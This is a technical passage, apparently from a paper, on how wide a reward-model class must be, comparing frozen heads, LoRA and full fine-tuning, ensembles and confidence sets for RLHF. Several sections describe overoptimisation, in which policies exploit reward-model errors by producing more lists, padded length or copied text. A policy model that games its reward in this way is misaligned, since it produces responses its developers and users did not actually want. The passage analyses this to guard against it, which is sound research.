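### What a linear head cannot express

A head on frozen features gives two responses the same reward if their hidden states are the same. For instance, if the hidden state doesn't encode whether a cited source exists, no setting of the head can reward honest citation.

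A head can also fail when the hidden state contains all the relevant information but in the wrong form. Suppose a joke adds 1 to the true reward in casual conversations and subtracts 1 in formal ones. If the hidden state has one feature for jokes and another for formality, adding a joke changes the joke feature by the same amount in both settings, so the head must reward jokes equally in both. If 80% of the comparisons are casual, the joke weight tends to 0.57, and the fitted reward favours jokes in formal conversations too. A third feature that is active only for jokes in formal settings would let the head represent the true reward. Large pretrained networks compute many such combinations, but not necessarily the ones that a particular set of preferences requires.

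A good fit to a small dataset is no evidence that the class contains the true reward, because a head with 4,096 weights can fit even random labels on a few thousand comparisons.

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove an extreme version of this limitation. They take a fully connected network with random weights, freeze only the first layer and allow any change to the later ones. With probability 1, no change to those layers makes the network equal to a given target, even if the target has just one layer. The result shows that trainable layers may not recover information lost in the frozen layers below them. It doesn't show that frozen features are bad in practice, because a pretrained first layer keeps much more useful information than a random one.

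### The rank at which adapters match a target

Zeng and Lee show that in a linear network with K layers, rank-r adapters on all the layers can together change the overall matrix by any matrix of rank up to rK, under a mild condition on the weights. If E is the difference between the target matrix and the frozen network's matrix, the smallest achievable error is the (rK + 1)-th singular value of E. Rank-16 adapters on 32 layers, for example, can correct the 512 strongest directions of E.

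For fully connected ReLU networks, adapters can match any smaller target exactly if

rank ≥ width × (depth of target)/(depth of frozen network),

when the second depth is a multiple of the first. Zeng and Lee also allow the biases to change. With a width of 4,096 and 32 frozen layers, an 8-layer target needs rank 1,024 and a one-layer target needs rank 128. The adapters then have at most about twice as many parameters as the target network. A lower rank is enough if the frozen network is already close to the target, in the sense that the differences between their weight matrices have low rank.

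For transformers, Zeng and Lee prove that rank d/2 is enough to match any target of the same size, where d is the embedding size. At d = 4,096, a rank-2,048 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, as many as the matrix itself. So the general guarantee applies only when the class is no longer narrow. The theorem also leaves out skip connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer and which practically all large transformers use.

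These ranks are sufficient but may not be necessary, because the proofs match a whole network, including its intermediate outputs, while a reward model has to match only one number per response, up to a constant for each prompt. In experiments with networks of width 16, the error came close to zero at rank 8, as the theory predicts, and at lower ranks when the frozen network had been pretrained on the target task. At low ranks, gradient training did better than the proof's construction in the ReLU networks.

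Zeng and Lee bound the approximation error of fully connected networks when the rank is below the required one. Their bound depends on the rank through singular values that fall as the rank rises, although *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) describes it as independent of the rank. The bound also multiplies each layer's error by the Frobenius norms of later layers. This norm is 64 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that preserves lengths. In an 8-layer target made of such matrices, the bound multiplies the first layer's error by at least 64⁷, or about 4 trillion. A developer therefore cannot get a useful value of ε_app from this bound, even if the rank is only slightly too low.

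### How much a wider class protects

A wide class is more likely to contain the true reward, but this gives no real protection if the class is so wide that its confidence set contains nearly everything. A class with 8 billion free weights may well contain the true reward, but its confidence set fails the constant-reward test, so FREEHAND can do no better than return the reference policy.

Returning the reference policy is still safer than acting on a small set around a wrong reward. In the length example, FREEHAND may choose a policy worse than the reference if it uses the one-feature class, but is guaranteed not to if it uses the wide class. But a developer who wants only that guarantee could deploy the reference policy without collecting any comparisons. A developer who fits the 8 billion weights and then optimises the single best fit isn't protected by the wide set, because that procedure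 never uses it.

The reply is weaker against classes of intermediate size. Suppose the frozen network in the length example also has a feature for quality. The class then has two weights and contains the true reward, which has weight 0 on length and 2 on quality. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for the length weight is 0 ± 0.076, which is less than twice as wide as before and centred on the right value. The second feature requires a few more nats of slack, whereas keeping w = 0 in the one-feature set required more than a thousand.

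A developer rarely knows which feature is missing, and may have to add thousands to include it. With 100,000 comparisons and an 80% fit, a head with 4,096 features passes the constant-reward test under the norm-based slack, so the developer has some room to add features.

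## What a narrower class costs reward models in practice

How closely a linear head or a low-rank adapter can fit human preferences is an empirical question. Several groups have trained reward models on the same comparisons with different numbers of trainable weights, so comparing their results gives a first estimate of how much accuracy a restriction loses.

### Low-rank adapters against full fine-tuning

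In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from Google's PaLM 2 S. For some models they trained every weight. For others they froze the network and added LoRA adapters to every attention matrix, which left less than 0.1% of the weights trainable. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out data, in percent.

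| Trained weights | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries | Using a phone interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 92.2 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.0 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 90.8 |

Rank-1 adapters fall short of full fine-tuning by 0.6 to 2.3 points. On harmlessness, rank 16 does 4.1 points worse than rank 8, although rank-16 adapters can make every change that rank-8 adapters can. Accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with rank on the first three tasks, so much of the variation is probably due to chance. On the smallest PaLM 2 model, adapters fall short of full fine-tuning by 0.9 to 2.4 points on the three language tasks but beat it on the phone-interface task.

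Losing two points of accuracy hardly changes the constant-reward test. If each helpfulness model were as confident as it is accurate, the limit on the slack would be 0.24 nats per comparison with every weight trained and 0.21 at rank 1, which trains less than a thousandth as many weights. But on a model with 8 billion weights, even rank-1 updates to every attention matrix have far too many parameters to pass the test with 100,000 comparisons.

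Later comparisons on related tasks also find little difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) trains a model with 0.6 billion weights to rank products by shoppers' preferences. With the same data and recipe, LoRA trained about 1% of the weights and scored 78.3, 73.9 and 71.6 on three test sets, while full fine-tuning scored 77.7, 73.0 and 71.0.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 random seeds for each method. LoRA reached 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within one point of zero. Those runs used a learning rate tuned for each method. With the original learning rates, LoRA was about two points behind. The choice of learning rate alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between rank 1 and full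 fine-tuning in Sidahmed and colleagues' table.

Tuning might also explain a conflicting result in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), where LoRA alone performed poorly on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. The researchers had to fine-tune the whole network on one preference dataset before training adapters on another. The network from the first stage can serve as θ0 if the two stages use separate labels.

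Adapters small enough to pass the test may lose more. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) trains TinyLoRA adapters for school mathematics on a model that already solves 76% of the problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120, but supervised training on worked answers reached only 83% and 84% at the same sizes. Fitting a reward to comparisons is also supervised training, though the analogy is loose because a worked answer contains many details to imitate and a comparison has only one label. The 80-bit safety judges, which are closer to reward models, lost 2 to 7 points on the largest dataset.

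Equal accuracy doesn't show that the smaller class contains the true reward. Reversing every preference on a subject that makes up 2% of comparisons would lower 80% accuracy by only 1.2 points, which most of these experiments could not distinguish from random variation. Both methods stopping at 80% isn't evidence either, because the remaining 20% may be noise in people's choices or may include preferences that neither class can express.

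### Heads on frozen features

Freezing the features lowers accuracy more than restricting the rank does, at least on data like the training data. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compares a head trained on frozen features with full fine-tuning, using 8,000 text comparisons. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a vision-language model with 2 billion weights, using 15,000 comparisons of responses about images from the public dataset RLAIF-V. The head in that study has 2,048 weights. All figures in the table are accuracies in percent.

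| Training data | Test data | Frozen head | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 text comparisons | New pairs from the same source | 62.2 | 66.1 |
| 8,000 text comparisons | HHH Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| 8,000 text comparisons | MT Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| 15,000 image comparisons | New pairs from the same source | 55.1 | 63.7 |
| 15,000 image comparisons | Multimodal RewardBench | 57.7 | 68.6 |
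| 15,000 image comparisons | The same, five categories | 54.4 | 61.3 |
| 15,000 image comparisons | VL-RewardBench, without overlap | 67.2 | 72.7 |

The frozen text head scored 3.9 points lower than the fully fine-tuned model on new pairs from the source of its training data, but 3.7 points higher on HHH Alignment, which comes from a different source. *Regularizing Hidden States* attributes the second result to full fine-tuning distorting the pretrained features when data are scarce, and notes that full fine-tuning can overtake the frozen head with enough data. A third model, with every weight trained but the hidden states regularised, beat both on all three tests.

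The image results show a larger loss for freezing, but each comes from a single run, and they don't measure how well the best head in the class could do. Li and colleagues trained another head on the same features with 15,000 pairs that needed no human labels. Each pair contained a real image caption and an altered copy, such as one with "red fence" changed to "blue fence". This head scored 58.4% on the five categories, so the class contains a reward at least 4 points better than the one learned from the RLAIF-V pairs. The class being too small therefore explains at most 3 of the 7 points between the frozen head and full fine-tuning. The rest comes from the comparisons or the training.

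A reward head's score also depends on which layer it reads. On a model with 4 billion weights and 36 layers, a head that reads the sixth layer from the top scored 5.8 points higher on the five categories than one that reads the last. Li and colleagues chose the layer with a labelled benchmark. A developer who chooses it with the training comparisons must count the heads on all 36 layers as one class, but this adds only log 36, or 3.6 nats, to the capacity term. The head's 2,048 weights add far more. With 15,000 comparisons, bracket counting gives them a slack of about 1.3 nats per comparison, so the head fails the constant-reward test however well it fits.

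A network may also solve a task that a head on its features can't. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (*Would I Lie To You?*, 2024) froze four Qwen 1.5 models and trained a small nonlinear module and a reward head on the hidden state of the final token. They used pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and compared the head's choices with those of the unmodified model, which picks the answer with the highest average log-probability. For the model with 1.8 billion weights, the head raised the score on the GLUE language tasks from 47.0 to 59.2 but lowered it on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, from 68.1 to 46.6. Scores for the other three models also rose on GLUE and fell on RACE.

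The network's probabilities evidently favor the right answer more often than the head does. One likely reason is that the log-probability draws on the hidden states at every word of the answer, while the head uses the state at only one. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović suggest that the frozen states lack the features needed for long passages. They also found that training converges more slowly when the backbone is frozen, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. When they trained all of their own 551-million-weight model, with a penalty on distance from its earlier weights, the head scored slightly higher on RACE than the log-probabilities did, with 62.5 against 61.6.

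### The same accuracy, different choices

Developers usually want a reward model to help choose responses or train a language model, not to predict comparisons. The simplest use is best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one.

Li and colleagues trained two heads from the same class, each with 2,048 weights on the same frozen features. One learned from caption edits that the image-text model CLIP could easily detect, the other from edits that it could hardly detect. The heads scored 60.3% and 59.7% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, one scored 78.4% and the other 72.0% at judging hallucinations, but the head that did better there did worse on reasoning, with 56.8% against 63.4%. The reward a developer gets therefore depends on the training pairs, and the difference is barely visible in the Multimodal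 RewardBench scores.

Higher accuracy didn't reliably improve best-of-N selection either. On hard questions about images, Li and colleagues compared each reward model with a majority vote among 16 answers. The head on the 2-billion-weight backbone beat the vote by 10.8 points, while the head on the 8-billion-weight backbone beat it by 7.2, even though the latter had scored higher on VL-RewardBench. Picking the answer with the highest likelihood under the untrained model beat the vote by 9.2 points.

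For captions, they retrained a head on 3,462 pairs of the language model's own outputs, one correct and one wrong, labelled by automatic checks. Selecting captions with this head reduced the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points compared with the model's ordinary output. But the head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while two heads trained on caption edits, which had not reduced that share, scored 66.9% and 68.2%. The automatic check for absent objects was used both to label some of the training pairs and to measure the 5.1-point reduction, which favours the retrained head.

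Benchmark pairs come from other models, but best-of-N selection depends on differences among one model's own responses. In FREEHAND's bound, this mismatch is a coverage problem, which can arise even when the reward class contains the true reward.

### What ensembles measure

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately and used together. If its members disagree about a response, the comparisons have left that response's reward uncertain. A confidence set contains every reward that fits the comparisons within the slack. If every ensemble member fits that well, the set is at least as wide as the ensemble's spread. It may be wider, because the ensemble contains only the few rewards that training found.

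Zhang and colleagues compared three designs, each with three members:

- fully separate models;
- three heads on one shared network, which they trained together with the heads;
- three heads, each with its own LoRA adapter, on a network that they had already fine-tuned.

All three designs gave better results than a single reward model when GPT-4 judged the responses. In best-of-N selection, the adapters did as well as the separate models. In reinforcement learning, where separate models took too much memory, the adapters did best. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 and the shared network scored 4.20 ± 0.10, but the difference is not clear. The shared-network design is also a poor test of a frozen head, because its features changed during training.

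*UMM-RM* (2025) describes several later designs, including one that averages the weights of reward models trained under different conditions. Averaging may make the reward more reliable, but it leaves a single model, so there is no disagreement between models to measure.

### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

Members that start from the same θ0 may share its errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, making 25 reward models per task and size.

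The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with 3 billion weights, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences became clear when they were used to select summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored its choice with the others. Models with the same pretraining as the selecting model gave the choice 89% of the improvement over a random summary that the selecting model gave it, while models with different pretraining gave it 76%. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining.

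An ensemble whose members share one θ0 therefore understates the uncertainty. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a response chosen by a reward model or a five-member ensemble beat an ordinary response. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the comparisons.

| Reward used for selection | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
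| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Varying the pretraining seed gave the better ensemble on both tasks. When PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, was the judge, the ensemble's advantage was clear for summaries but not statistically significant for replies.

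Taking the minimum over an ensemble's members resembles FREEHAND's planning against the worst reward, but it did worse than taking the mean. Part of an ensemble's benefit may therefore come from averaging out random errors. The two methods also differ in that the minimum here applies to one response at a time, whereas FREEHAND compares a policy's average reward with the reference's.

Reinforcement learning optimises the reward more strongly than picking the best of 64 samples does. With the smallest models and a very weak penalty for leaving the original policy, the judge's average score for summaries was −1.78 with a single reward model, −1.31 with an ensemble of five models that differed in fine-tuning seed, and −0.82 with an ensemble of five that differed in pretraining seed. With a penalty ten times stronger, all three scored between −0.40 and −0.37. Ensembles reduced the damage from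 too much optimisation but did not prevent it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, but it uses a larger reward model instead of people as the "true" reward. This makes the true reward easy to measure, though other language models may learn it more easily than they would learn human preferences.

### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors on which the whole ensemble agreed, even when its members came from five different pretraining seeds. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Penalizing disagreement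 has little effect on such responses because the reward models mostly agree on them.

This could happen even if the class contains the true reward. Lists are equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the class may contain other rewards that explain the comparisons equally well without favouring lists, but that five ordinary training runs didn't find. A full confidence set would include those rewards, and FREEHAND would then treat lists as risky. If the class contains no such reward, every member of the confidence set would favour lists, and no search within the class could reveal the error. To look for such a reward, a developer could add a penalty on lists to the training loss and check whether the log-likelihood stays within the slack. If it does, the class contains a reward that casts doubt on lists. If it doesn't, either the class is too narrow or people do prefer lists.

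Eisenstein and colleagues make a related criticism of confidence sets such as Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid, which account for the limited number of comparisons but not for uncertainty in the pretrained features. One response is to combine the classes reachable from several pretrained networks, so that the true reward needs to belong to only one of these classes. If five classes have equal bracketing numbers, combining them raises the capacity term by only log 5, or 1.6 nats. However, the coverage coefficient may rise, and the union cannot correct an error that all five classes make unavoidable.

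Networks from different developers may share fewer errors than networks that differ only in their seed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". In an earlier study, one developer trained a reward model from each family on the same preference data. The highest-scoring answers were variants of "Love" for the Gemma model and variants of "Freedom" for the Llama model.

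Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the base models' word probabilities, before any reward training. It appeared in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and generally grew with model size. They also trained reward models from both families with identical settings, varying the source and amount of preference data. They report that the difference was surprisingly durable.

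Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons between one-word answers like these, so training might leave each model's inherited preferences largely in place even if both classes contain the true reward. A tight limit on the distance from θ0 makes this more likely, because it leaves less room to correct those preferences. Li and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the backbone in their frozen heads. When they trained heads by the same recipe on two sizes of one model family, the reward fell with response length on the smaller backbone (correlation −0.57) and rose with it on the larger one (+0.44).

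## Choosing the class from the data

A developer who doesn't know how wide the reward class must be could define several classes, each contained in the next: a linear head, a head with rank-1 adapters, then rank 2, and so on up to the full network. The developer could then use the comparisons to choose between them. Arunan similarly recommends training LoRA at several ranks and stopping where the validation loss levels off.

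### What selection costs

To choose among K classes after seeing the labels, the developer allows each class a failure probability of δ/K instead of δ. The slack of each confidence set then rises by log K. For seven classes the increase is 1.9 nats, which is small next to the norm-based slack of 2,180 nats that a frozen head has at 100,000 comparisons.

A radius measured after training needs a similar correction because it was not fixed in advance. The developer can fix a grid of radii before training and round the measured radius up to the next one, for example if the weights end up 0.023 from θ0. A grid with 10% steps that spans a factor of a million has 146 radii. Using it adds 5.0 nats to the slack and overstates the radius by at most 10%.

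These corrections deal only with noise, so they don't help if the developer picks a class that excludes the true reward. Likewise, the measured radius is the distance from θ0 to the fitted reward, and the true reward may be further away.

The choice also depends on what the developer wants to optimise. Lamb and colleagues compared choosing among nine LoRA-GT configurations by tightest certificate and by lowest error on held-out examples, for a safety judge with 1 billion weights. On Egida, their smallest dataset, the configuration with the tightest certificate had a certified error of 0.394 and a test error of 0.204. The one with the lowest held-out error had a certified error of 0.568 and a test error of 0.168. Averaged over all four datasets, the test errors were close, at 0.217 and 0.209 respectively. Either choice is safe here, because these certificates, unlike FREEHAND's confidence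 set, don't require any class to contain the truth.

### Why a confidence set cannot adapt like an estimator

For many problems, no confidence set can be valid over the wide class and also shrink to the narrow class's width whenever the narrow class is good enough.

Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On adaptive inference and confidence bands*, study this for probability densities of unknown smoothness. Smooth densities form a small class inside a larger class of rougher ones, and are easier to estimate. Some estimators achieve the best rate for each class without knowing which one the density belongs to. A confidence band gives an interval for the density at every point. It is honest if, beyond some sample size, it has its promised coverage for every density in the larger class at once. An honest band cannot adapt as these estimators do. According to a 1997 theorem by Low, which Hoffmann and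 Nickl restate, it is too wide for smooth densities by a factor that grows without limit. They also quote Robins and van der Vaart (2006), who explain that an adaptive estimator "does not reveal which model it adapts to". *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) adapts Hoffmann and Nickl's proofs to regression, which is closer to learning from comparisons.

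The obstacle is that a narrow confidence set would have to rule out rewards just outside the small class. Carpentier, Klopp and colleagues (2016) give a general version of this argument in *Adaptive confidence sets for matrix completion*. Let G₀ be the small class and G the large one. Suppose a confidence set contains the true reward with 95% probability whenever the true reward is in G, and has width at most w with 95% probability whenever the true reward is in G₀.

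1. Use the set as a test. Declare the true reward to be outside G₀ if the set contains any reward further than w from G₀.
2. If the true reward is in G₀, then with at least 90% probability the set contains it and has width at most w. Everything in the set is then within w of G₀, so the test gives a false alarm at most 10% of the time.
3. If the true reward is in G but further than w from G₀, the set contains it with 95% probability, so the test misses it at most 5% of the time.
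4. The two error rates therefore add up to at most 15%. If no test can do this well with N comparisons, no such confidence set exists.

The set must be at least as wide as the smallest departure from G₀ that a test can reliably detect, and detecting a smaller departure takes more data.

A common shortcut is to drop a feature, such as the number of citations, whenever its fitted weight is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. If the true weight is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, the developer drops the feature about half the time, and the resulting class excludes the true reward. Collecting more comparisons shrinks the standard error, but the same failure then occurs at a smaller true weight.

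Hoffmann and Nickl call a band "dishonest" if it eventually covers each fixed density but the sample size it needs depends on the density. They warn against relying on such a band at a fixed sample size. They also show that honest adaptation becomes possible if one excludes densities close to the smooth class but outside it, and that natural priors give these densities very little probability. For reward models, a similar exclusion would mean assuming that people either don't care about citations at all or care enough for the data to show it. That assumption is hard to justify because weak preferences are common.

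### The exception for low-rank matrices

The obstacle matters less if the narrow class is itself hard to estimate. Carpentier and Nickl (2015), in *On signal detection and confidence sets for low rank inference problems*, study a model in which each observation is a random linear combination of the entries of a d × d matrix, plus normal noise of variance 1. With p = d² entries and N observations, the smallest matrix that a test can distinguish from zero has a Frobenius norm of about

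p^(1/4)/√N or N^(−1/4), whichever is smaller.

With 100,000 observations, the departure to allow for is 0.025 for 4,096 entries and at most 0.056 for any number of entries, leaving out constants. A single weight chosen in advance can be estimated to within about 0.003, so an honest confidence set over all 4,096 would be at least eight times too wide for it. But a rank-1 change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can only be estimated to within about 0.20, so allowing for departures of 0.056 adds comparatively little.

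In *Uncertainty Quantification for Matrix Compressed Sensing and Quantum Tomography Problems* (2015), Carpentier, Eisert and colleagues construct a set that takes advantage of this. They fit a matrix to one half of the data and measure its average squared prediction error on the other half. Subtracting the noise variance gives an unbiased estimate of the squared distance between the fitted and true matrices. This estimate is off by about 1/√N, or 0.003 at N = 100,000, compared with a squared error of 0.04 for the rank-1 fit. The width of the set therefore roughly matches the error of the fit, even when the true rank is unknown. This holds as long as N is at most d², or 16.8 million here.

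For the result to carry over to adapters fitted to comparisons, the reward would have to be nearly linear in the weight change, and three further conditions would have to hold:

- **Even coverage of directions.** The measurements must respond equally to every direction of change, so that the prediction error reveals the error in the matrix. Comparisons vary far more in some directions than in others. Carpentier, Eisert and colleagues give an example in which each measurement reads one coefficient of the matrix. If the only nonzero coefficient is one that nobody measured, the data look the same as for a zero matrix.
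- **The right measure of error.** The result is for the Frobenius norm. For the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, Carpentier and Nickl prove that a set valid for all ranks up to k can be too wide for a rank-1 matrix by a factor of √k, or 4 when k is 16. The Frobenius norm is enough to bound a policy's error if the policy's shift away from the reference has a limited Frobenius norm. If only the largest singular value of that shift is limited, the bound needs the nuclear norm.
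- **Known noise, or repeated measurements.** The subtraction requires the noise variance. In matrix completion, where each observation is a noisy reading of one entry, Carpentier, Klopp and colleagues prove that adaptation to a low rank generally fails if the variance is unknown and nobody reads an entry twice. If the wide class allows rank 16 and the true rank is 1, the squared width is too large by a factor of about 4. With repeated readings, adaptation is possible even if the variance is unknown.

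Ordinary preference data do not meet the last condition. A label's variance, p(1 − p), depends on the unknown winning probability p. If a model predicts q, its expected squared error on the label is p − 2pq + q². A single label is not enough to separate the part of this error due to label noise from the part due to error in q.

For example, suppose people choose at random in every pair, or suppose instead that one response in each pair, picked by chance, wins 80% of the time. With one label per pair, both cases produce a sequence of fair coin flips, so no test can distinguish them, however many pairs there are. If the wide class contains rewards of both kinds, an honest set has to allow for errors of 0.3 in the predicted probabilities even when the constant reward is true.

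Two labels per pair make the cases easy to tell apart. Two people agree 50% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second, so about 80 pairs are enough to distinguish them with 5% error either way. Carpentier, Klopp and colleagues suggest that services such as Netflix encourage users to give multiple ratings. Repeats seldom arise by chance. If 50,000 readings fall at random on the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, only about 75 pairs of readings share an entry. A developer would have to plan for repeats and collect them from different people, because a second answer from someone who remembers their first isn't independent.

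### Checks on held-out comparisons

A developer can still test whether a particular class is too narrow by fitting a wider class to one part of the comparisons and the narrow class to the held-out rest. The developer then compares the two fits on the held-out part, which favors the narrow class because it was fitted there. If the wider fit's log-likelihood is still more than 3 nats higher, the developer can reject the narrow class. By the split-sample argument of Wasserman and colleagues, the chance of rejecting a class that contains the true reward is at most 5%. The test assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so a large gap could also mean that this model is wrong.

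In the example with a feature for length but none for quality, the best length-only reward has a log-loss 0.22 nats per comparison higher than the true reward's. If the reward fitted in the wider class is close to the true one, the expected total gap over 50 held-out comparisons is about 11 nats, which is usually enough to reject the narrow class.

The test is much weaker when both classes are large. Suppose the developer doubles a frozen head's 4,096 features by adding another layer's hidden state, and uses 50,000 comparisons for each part. Estimation noise raises the wider fit's held-out loss by about 0.08 nats per comparison, and fitting noise in the held-out part lowers the narrow head's loss by about 0.04. The missing features must therefore reduce the loss by more than 0.12 nats per comparison before the test can be expected to reject the narrow head. Even when the approximation error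 ε_app is as large as 0.49, the reduction can be below this threshold, yet an error of 0.05 was enough to make the repaired policy bound nearly useless.

The developer could instead fit both heads to the first part, which reduces the threshold to about 0.04 nats. But this only shows which fitted reward predicts better, and a narrow class that contains the true reward can also predict worse by chance.

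Adding one suspected feature, such as length, to the head gives a much more sensitive test. In large samples, an improvement of about 2 nats in total log-likelihood is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000 comparisons, that is only 0.00002 nats per comparison. However, the developer has to guess which feature is missing.

### Validating one reward model

A developer can use comparisons that played no part in training to bound the error of one finished reward model, without asking whether its class contains the true reward. Lamb and colleagues give two such bounds for judges. The simpler one, the held-out bound for LoRA judges, adds √(log(1/δ)/(2m)) to the measured error. With m = 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, a measured error of 20% gives a guarantee of 21.2%. The other bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which accounts for error rates near zero varying less from sample to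 sample. It lowers the guarantee from 21.2% to 21.0% for a measured error of 20%, and from 6.2% to 5.5% for a measured error of 5%. Choosing the best of ten models on the same held-out comparisons adds log 10 to log(1/δ), which raises the simpler guarantee from 21.2% to 21.6%.

These bounds hold even if the true reward is outside every class the developer considered. But a 20% error rate includes both the model's mistakes and disagreement between people, so it doesn't measure how far the model's rewards are from the true ones.

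Labeling each pair twice can separate the two. If y and y′ are independent labels for the same pair and the model predicts q, the product (y − q)(y′ − q) averages exactly (p − q)². Carpentier, Klopp and colleagues use the same product for repeated matrix entries. Suppose 50,000 held-out pairs each have two labels, and the true probabilities are all 80% or 20%. For a perfect model, the average product is typically within 0.0007 of zero, and the 95% upper limit on the root-mean-square error in probability is typically about 0.034. If rewards range from 0 to 1.39, that limit corresponds to an error of at most 0.21 in reward differences.

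The developer multiplies the bound on the reward model's error by a coverage coefficient to get a guarantee for a policy. Without a confidence set that contains the true reward, the data must cover both the chosen policy and the target policy.

### Errors that no held-out comparison can reveal

All these checks use pairs from the same source as the training data. If two rewards agree on every pair this source can produce, they give the labels the same distribution. Any test on these pairs then flags a problem equally often under both rewards, even if they differ on other responses.

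The length example shows how a confounded dataset can hide a serious error. The held-out gap between the length-only reward and the true one is 0.22 nats when the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, and 0.13 nats when it is better in 90%. If the longer answer is always better, the gap is zero because the length-only reward predicts every comparison as well as the true reward does, even though it still favours padding.

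Held-out data can also miss subjects that are merely rare. If one comparison in 10,000 concerns a given subject, a held-out set of 10,000 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing none about it.

Lamb and colleagues restrict their certificates to the distribution that supplied the examples. The developer needs a new certificate after changing the model that generates the responses, its system prompt, its sampling settings or the mix of prompts. Training a policy against a reward model deliberately changes the model that generates the responses. To check the reward model on the new responses, the developer needs people to compare some of them. With 1,000 such comparisons, the simpler validation bound adds 3.9 percentage points to the measured error rate. Further training changes the policy's responses again, so the old comparisons no longer provide a guarantee.
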